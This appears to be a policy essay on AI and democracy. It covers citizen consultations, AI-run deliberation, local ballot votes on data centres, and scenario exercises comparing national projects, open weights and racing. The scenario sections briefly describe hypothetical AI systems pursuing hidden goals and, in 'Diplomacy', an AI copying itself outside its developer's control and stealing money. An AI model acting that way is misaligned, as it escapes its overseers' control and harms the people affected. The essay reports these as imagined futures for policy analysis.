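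From 2015, Taiwan's public consultations used Polis, software that lets people post short statements and vote on other people's, but not reply to them. A statistical program then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that have support in every group. In a consultation about Uber, taxi drivers and Uber users formed opposing groups but agreed on points such as passenger insurance, and the government included several of these in its new rules. In 2024, after about 450 people discussed fraudulent online advertisements in small video groups with an AI facilitator, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. But the government decided in each case whether to act, so citizens could advise it but not overrule it.

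Newer results are less encouraging than the 2024 experiment. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement or make participation more equal. Participants still preferred having one, mostly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". It is a danger in politics because a government could use a pleasant discussion to win consent for a decision that participants barely influenced. Sharoff also describes a study of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it. Sceptics of AI were especially reluctant, so their views might be missing from such discussions.

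Another limit is that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator works. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore experiments with AI representatives that deliberate for people. Voters have shown little enthusiasm for handing over more than deliberation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, a candidate who promised government by AI got only 516 votes in 2022, fewer than in an earlier election.

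### Organising, and the risk to direct democracy

AI makes some of the work of organizing easier for citizens who agree with each other. With its help, a small group without a lawyer could draft a ballot initiative, translate its leaflets and answer questions from thousands of supporters.

The political scientist David Altman sees a danger in this. In many places, citizens can propose a law and force a public vote on it by collecting enough signatures. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, regards such votes as a safety valve that releases discontent before it turns into something worse. They work partly because they are hard to arrange. A campaign that has to recruit volunteers and argue with people for a year usually has real support, and voters have time to hear the other side.

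Altman imagines a European country in 2029 in which a secretly financed AI system finds public anger about immigration and drafts an initiative for mass deportation. It directs volunteers to the people most likely to sign and fills online forums with fake personas of mothers and retired soldiers. The proposal passes with 58 per cent of the vote and causes a constitutional crisis. The campaign follows every legal step, and real citizens sign and vote, but much of the apparent public demand is fake.

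The fictional scenario combines two problems. Fake supporters deceive voters about what other people think, while too many genuine initiatives would overload them. Someone who spends five hours studying a ballot can give an hour to each of five proposals, but only six minutes to each of fifty. Requiring more signatures would reduce the number of initiatives, but it would hurt volunteer campaigns more than rich ones that can pay people to collect signatures.

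Evidence from 2026 suggests that petition signatures are still hard to get. Opponents of data centres in Ohio tried to force a statewide vote on banning large ones. Polls favoured them, but they didn't get the 413,487 signatures they needed by 1 July (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). AI can write a petition, but in Ohio people still have to collect the signatures in person. That protection would be weaker where people can sign online.

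### Data centres on the ballot

Ohio's campaigners did much better locally. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Five places banned data centres completely and twelve banned them partially, often by limiting power demand to 25 megawatts.

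The votes are a useful test because citizens started most of them. Of the 38 measures in a September count, 31 had reached the ballot through petitions. The industry was also willing to spend heavily on politics that year. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $250 million on the congressional races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) found that most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

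Money may have mattered more in the June congressional primary lost by Alex Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Two AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Because that total includes support for Bores, it isn't proof that the industry's spending caused his defeat.

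It is less certain whether the local votes will be binding. Ten of the year's 50 measures were only advisory. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters approved a 25-megawatt limit, but the developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there. Prologis sued the city nine days after the vote. It argues that the city had issued valid permits, that it had spent more than $42 million relying on them, and that voters can't cancel them afterwards (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Officials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved another project because its developers had applied before the rules changed.

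Courts protect builders from retroactive rules for the same reason that they protect a family halfway through building a house. But this protection also rewards companies that get permits before the neighbours have organised. Voters still have power, and those who acted early did better. In Monterey Park, California, the developer withdrew in March, and in June residents passed a ban that future councils cannot overturn, as Governing reports.

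A town can also keep a data centre out without reducing the number that companies build. If a company could use any of 100 towns, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would accept (1 − 0.95^100). Broader limits would be more effective. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) counts more than 300 local moratoriums in 45 states, though most are temporary. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses, and that Democrats won control of Georgia's electricity regulator. Higher levels of government could also overrule the towns. A new federal law speeds up permits for power plants, but Hunter notes that data centres rarely need federal permits,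 so states and towns still make most of the decisions for now.

The votes in Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also concerned buildings, not the use of AI. The campaigners talk mainly about electricity bills and pollution. Voting to keep a data centre out of a town doesn't decide whether its owner may sell surveillance to the police. Still, AI companies need land, water and power, and residents can refuse these even if automation makes their work unnecessary. That gives citizens some bargaining power, as long as local votes count.

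### Which measures have evidence

Some protections have done well in experiments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI shifted people's beliefs in both directions. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

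AI can also help the losing side accept an honest election result, which they must do for the vote to settle who governs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Participants became less confident in their own claim after discussing it with an AI that checked it, and the firmest believers changed most.

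| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Telling models to be accurate | Experiments | Whoever controls the model can remove the instruction |
| AI conversations that correct false beliefs | Experiments | People have to agree to take part |
| AI mediators for small groups | Experiments with mixed results | Governments can ignore the outcome |
| Polis consultations | Used for real laws, without a controlled trial | Governments can ignore the outcome |
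| Local votes on data centres | Used in dozens of towns | They cover where companies build, not what AI does |
| AI agents that check politicians | Knowledge experiment and Brazil's Rosie | They can't see secret records |
| Watermarks on AI-made content | Proposed by Altman | Users of open-weight models can leave them out |
| Public-interest AI platforms | Proposed by Altman | A hostile government might take them over |
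| Independent audits of chatbots | Proposed by Altman and by Velez and colleagues | Replies differ from user to user |

Among the untested proposals, audits look the most promising. Auditors would regularly ask a chatbot the same political questions and watch for changes in its answers. They could use ordinary accounts and would not need permission from the company or the government, so audits could continue under a government that disliked them. Audits would work best against a slant that every user received. An instruction to argue against each user's own opinion, like the one Velez and colleagues used, would be harder to detect because the answers would lean in different directions and might look balanced on average. To detect it, auditors would need volunteers with known and varied views to share their conversations.

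## How policy choices perform in different scenarios

Regular audits of chatbots would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Some larger choices are harder because they could do good in one future and harm in another. For example, putting all frontier development into one national project might keep dangerous models away from criminals, or it might give a future president the means to rule without consent. Planners use scenario exercises to compare such choices across possible futures.

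### What a scenario exercise can show

A scenario is a detailed story about a possible future. Its writers pick a few important uncertainties, decide how each one turns out, and work out what might follow. Planners can test a policy in each scenario to see where it fails. Suppose a government wants to retrain displaced office workers as programmers. In all five of the British government's scenarios for 2030, AI outperforms experts at software engineering, so the plan looks bad even though nobody knows which scenario is closest to the truth.

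Scenarios can't show how likely a future is. If three out of five scenarios end badly, that doesn't make the chance of a bad outcome 60 per cent, because the writers chose which scenarios to include. Scenarios also can't prove that one thing causes another, because the writers supplied both the cause and the effect.

Four exercises from 2025 and 2026 took different approaches. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, looked for the outcomes with the biggest effects rather than the most likely ones. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, updates a 2023 exercise. In that exercise, researchers gave five uncertainties two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the ones that didn't make sense, and experts voted for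 five of the remaining 13.

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contains five stories with two endings each. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, described two hopeful futures. In "Tool AI", developers build powerful systems with little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology independently and concentrate on defences.

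| Exercise | Method | Deciding uncertainties | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Literature review and 26 expert interviews | How many actors develop AGI, and which countries gain power | Eight, including American leadership, war and an AI takeover |
| Government Office for Science | Research, workshops and scores from 1 to 5 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement and cooperation | Five for 2030 |
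| Centre for Future Generations | Research and expert consultation | Speed of progress and centralisation | Ten, in pairs |
| Foresight Institute | Expert interviews and feedback | Whether developers limit AI's autonomy or spread control of it | Two for 2035 |

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development, and many of their interviewees agreed. The scenarios can't confirm this, because the researchers paired both centralised and decentralised development with the same four results: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development stops. These results also leave out how free each country's citizens are. "The New '90s" scenario, for example, counts as a success because America leads the world, whether or not Americans could still remove their government.

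The British scores make it easier to compare futures with similar technology:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

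AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. But unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth, where laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work. It reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy, where companies automate whatever they can. Both scenarios leave out any response from the British government so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change.

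Each pair of endings from the Centre for Future Generations shares a history up to a turning point, which helps readers see what made the difference. Sometimes the difference is luck. One pair depends on whether an enormous training run works, and another on whether researchers learn to detect when an AI is lying, and no government can simply choose either result.

### Assumptions that events have overtaken

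In "Plateau", the slowest scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI agents lose track of long tasks and progress levels off by late 2026, but this didn't happen. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI, showing that the length of software tasks the best models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. This makes the two slower British scenarios look dated too, because in both of them AI still struggles to produce original ideas in 2030. Progress could still slow down, but from a higher level than in these scenarios.

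Plateau also describes the largest models of mid-2026 as using well over 10^27 operations in training. In several of the stories, governments ban open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 or 10^27 operations. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Either ban would therefore let a developer publish a model as capable as those Claude models.

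The Tool AI path would now require governments to withdraw or restrict products that people use, because companies already sell agents that work for hours without supervision. The experts the Foresight Institute interviewed mostly saw Tool AI as an interim step that would keep the option of AGI open.

In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario from Britain's Government Office for Science, the American government controls when even close allies can use the best models, which surpass human experts from 2029. The office published the scenario on 15 June 2026, three days after a real American order cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models.

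### One national project or several developers

If one organisation controls the most capable AI, whoever controls that organisation may escape every check, but governments may be unable to stop misuse if anybody can build or copy such AI. The dangers of centralisation and ungoverned decentralisation therefore correspond to the two ways out of the narrow corridor, a state that dominates society and a state that can't govern. In "The Wild Frontier", a scenario from Pavel and colleagues, AGI is cheap and export controls fail, and governments have to deal with criminals, political radicals and hostile states that all have AGI at the same time.

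Reducing one danger can increase the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of having its model stolen and a 5 per cent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power. Moving from one developer to five equally strong and independent ones raises the chance of at least one theft from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5), but lowers the chance that would-be dictators control a majority of developers from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

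This works only if the developers are independent. A president who can make all five companies obey, as the American government made Anthropic obey in June 2026, has nearly as much power as one who runs a national project.

The strongest argument for a national project is that AI might become too dangerous to spread. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of its development. One well-guarded project would give thieves fewer targets. It would also have no domestic competitor, so its managers would be freer to stop when a test went wrong.

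The strongest argument for having several AI developers is that people inside and outside government can compare them, switch between them, and refuse to rely on any one. In "Arms race", from the Centre for Future Generations, only about 200 people know about a secret American AI project. Other employees are lied to about it, and Congress learns very little. But China finds out quickly and merges its AI companies into a state consortium. The project therefore weakens democratic control at home without hiding anything important from China, and the world splits further.

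A national project could spread its gains widely, but citizens would depend on the government's goodwill. Having several private developers doesn't guarantee shared prosperity either. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, profits leave Britain, and only half of the workers replaced by AI find new jobs.

Several experts interviewed by Pavel and colleagues favoured a partnership between AI companies and governments, with some international cooperation. This could preserve competition and add public supervision. It could also become a national project in effect, so the safeguards on state use of AI would have to be in place before the partnership starts.

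### Open or restricted model weights

Open weights make it harder for a company or government to cut people off. The Centre for Future Generations illustrates this well in the two endings of "Big AI", because in both the United States restricts open-weight models that took more than 10^26 operations to train:

- In "The agent economy", Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open. A European company builds a competitive model, and dissatisfied users can leave the American suppliers.
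- In "Silicon blackmail", the United States applies its restriction abroad and threatens to withhold chips from anyone who ignores it. Europe has no good alternative when American companies suspend their services in a dispute over regulation.

An American restriction does much less harm to other countries if they can still develop open models themselves.

The strongest argument for restricting weights is that nobody can recall them after publication. In the "Decentralised mayhem" ending of Plateau, a company publishes a powerful model with protections against harmful retraining. A research group removes the protections within months, and hackers use altered copies against shops, transport networks and local governments. The EU then creates a cyber police force with emergency powers, while small businesses have to buy protection from companies with closed models. Openness could therefore strengthen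 both the state and the largest companies if it causes a crisis.

Open weights also help governments monitor their citizens and help citizens run AI beyond their government's reach. A ruler with his own AI developers would gain less from open weights than a poor dictatorship would.

Restricting access does not by itself make AI safe. Take-Off has narrow access but a security score of only 1, lower than the 2 for Open Frontier, which has the widest access of the British scenarios. In Take-Off, an American partnership closely guards the best models, but the leading system has secretly developed goals of its own.

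A compromise is to publish weights after a delay, so that defenders can use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get it. The effect depends on how fast AI advances. By METR's figures for 2024 to 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every three months, while an earlier estimate was every seven months. If open models lag by 18 months, as they do in Transformation Economy, the best private models can handle tasks about six times as long at the slower rate and nearly 60 times as long at the faster one. The faster rate gives defenders a larger head start but also gives whoever controls the private models more power over everyone else.

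Open weights support shared prosperity mainly by keeping prices low. They don't give people the chips needed to run models, and they don't replace lost wages. The d/acc path has a similar weakness. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the Foresight Institute's launch post, well-off communities can afford backup systems that last several days, while poorer regions stay exposed to power cuts. The Tool AI path includes publicly owned funds that pay dividends from AI and robots, which would address income more directly.

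### Racing rivals or agreeing limits

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. A newsletter from RAND compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to betray the other although both would do better by cooperating. Whether the comparison fits depends on how dangerous racing is. These invented figures show what one country gains or loses:

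| What the country does | Rival accepts limits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts limits, if racing is safe | 3 | 0 |
| Races, if racing is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Accepts limits, if racing could cause a global disaster | 3 | −2 |
| Races, if racing could cause a global disaster | 2 | −1 |

If racing is safe, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does. The lower rows subtract 2 from both countries whenever either one races, because a disaster would hurt everybody. The country then does better by matching its rival. It should accept limits if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to keep to them, so inspections could make an agreement possible even between governments that dislike each other.

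The case for racing is strongest if China would race whatever the United States did. In "Authoritarian Advantage", a scenario from Pavel and colleagues, China leads in using AI and sells surveillance systems across Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. AI also gives dictators honest advice, which frightened officials often withhold. A democracy that stopped racing first might therefore make authoritarian control more common elsewhere.

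In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. One reason to take this seriously is that governments might fight over an imagined advantage, and a working system would leave them less to guess about.

Being first to AGI may matter less than advocates of racing assume. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, influence or military power, and might fail. CNAS recommends that Washington hold talks with China about AGI and also prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. Washington could do both, but evidence of those preparations would make the talks much harder.

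Racing can also weaken democracy at home. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to advise the American government after AGI was developed. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief could lead a government to bypass those procedures even if there is no first-mover advantage.

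An international agreement to limit AI also has risks. In the scenario "Diplomacy", from the Centre for Future Generations, an AI system copies itself outside its developer's control and steals about $140,000. The United States and China later agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but allow secret research to continue. The ban is fairly easy for governments to check because releases are visible, but it leaves the most capable AI with the two governments and a few companies, where citizens can't examine it.

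What happens next depends partly on progress in safety research. In the "Licensed utopia" ending, researchers learn to detect deception, and an international treaty lets a few companies develop advanced AI under inspection. The companies pay a 25 per cent tax, and treaty members share the revenue according to population and need. In "Unstable pause", researchers outside the companies can't study the best models, and safety work falls behind. In 2031 both governments announce limited trials of AI that can do research. They call the trials confidence-building measures, but their generals privately treat them as a race.

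In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people need to keep meaningful control over their lives with AI, and that this requires enough stability between rivals. An agreement that kept the peace but hid AI from voters would provide the stability without the control.

### "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines answers to all three questions. It opposes a crash national project to build superintelligence because rivals would see it as a threat. It calls for tight controls on advanced chips and on the weights of the most dangerous models, and for the United States to compete by using AI widely and making more chips at home.

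*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that deterrence will prevent any country from gaining complete dominance. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that saw a rival approaching dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance.

Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and do it lasting damage. In the Arms race scenario, an American cyberattack delays the Chinese project by a month, and China's reply achieves little because the American data centres have backup generators. Neither side stops. One ending has war over Taiwan and missile strikes on data centres, while the other has a nuclear standoff followed by inspections by third-party auditors. These events are invented, but they illustrate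 a real weakness in the strategy, which is that sabotage that delays a rival by only a month may provoke it more than deter it.

Deterrence makes most sense when AI advances at a moderate speed, so that a lead would be decisive but takes long enough to build that others can notice. If AI advances slowly, a short lead matters little and attacking a data centre would be hard to justify. If it advances very fast, a rival might discover the project too late to stop it.

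The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose would protect governments from each other, but it would not protect citizens from their own government. A president could automate the police without AI advanced enough to alarm a foreign rival. Controls on model weights would make The Wild Frontier less likely but leave citizens more dependent on approved suppliers. Wide use of AI could raise incomes, though their strategy would still need taxes or shared ownership to make sure most people benefited.

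### The choices compared

The table gives judgements based on these arguments, since nobody can yet measure the effects. The last column marks choices whose results could differ greatly depending on how fast AI advances or who governs.

| Choice | Authoritarian control | Fragmentation | Shared prosperity | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Higher risk, especially in secret | Less at home, more between blocs | The government decides who gains | Speed and who governs |
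| Several developers under independent supervision | Lower risk | Some risk of leaks | Better if they really compete | Who governs |
| Several developers without supervision | Lower at first, higher if a crisis brings emergency powers | High risk at home | Fast adopters gain most | Speed |
| Open weights | Harder to monopolise AI, but any police force can use it | Less dependence on foreign suppliers, more crime | Lower prices | Speed and who governs |
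| Restricted weights | More power for whoever controls access | Less misuse, more dependence | Higher prices and profits | Speed and who governs |
| Racing | More secrecy and fewer checks | More rivalry between blocs | Possibly faster growth, unevenly shared | Speed and who governs |
| Agreed limits | Lower only if outsiders can inspect | Less rivalry if both sides comply | Slower growth, but a treaty could share it | Speed and who governs |

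Governments have to choose a policy before they know how fast AI will advance, so it also matters whether they can reverse the choice later. A government can delay publishing model weights, but it can't take them back once they are published. It can leave an agreement, though it may struggle to negotiate another. It could in principle close a national AI project, but by then the officials in charge might owe their power to it.

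Delaying publication and having several supervised developers keeps more options open than publishing immediately or relying on a single project. Very fast progress would weaken this argument, because even a short delay could then give the developers and their supervisors an enormous advantage. The outcome depends just as much on who governs. A national project would be less risky in Denmark, where courts and the legislature can check the executive, than in a country where they no longer do.
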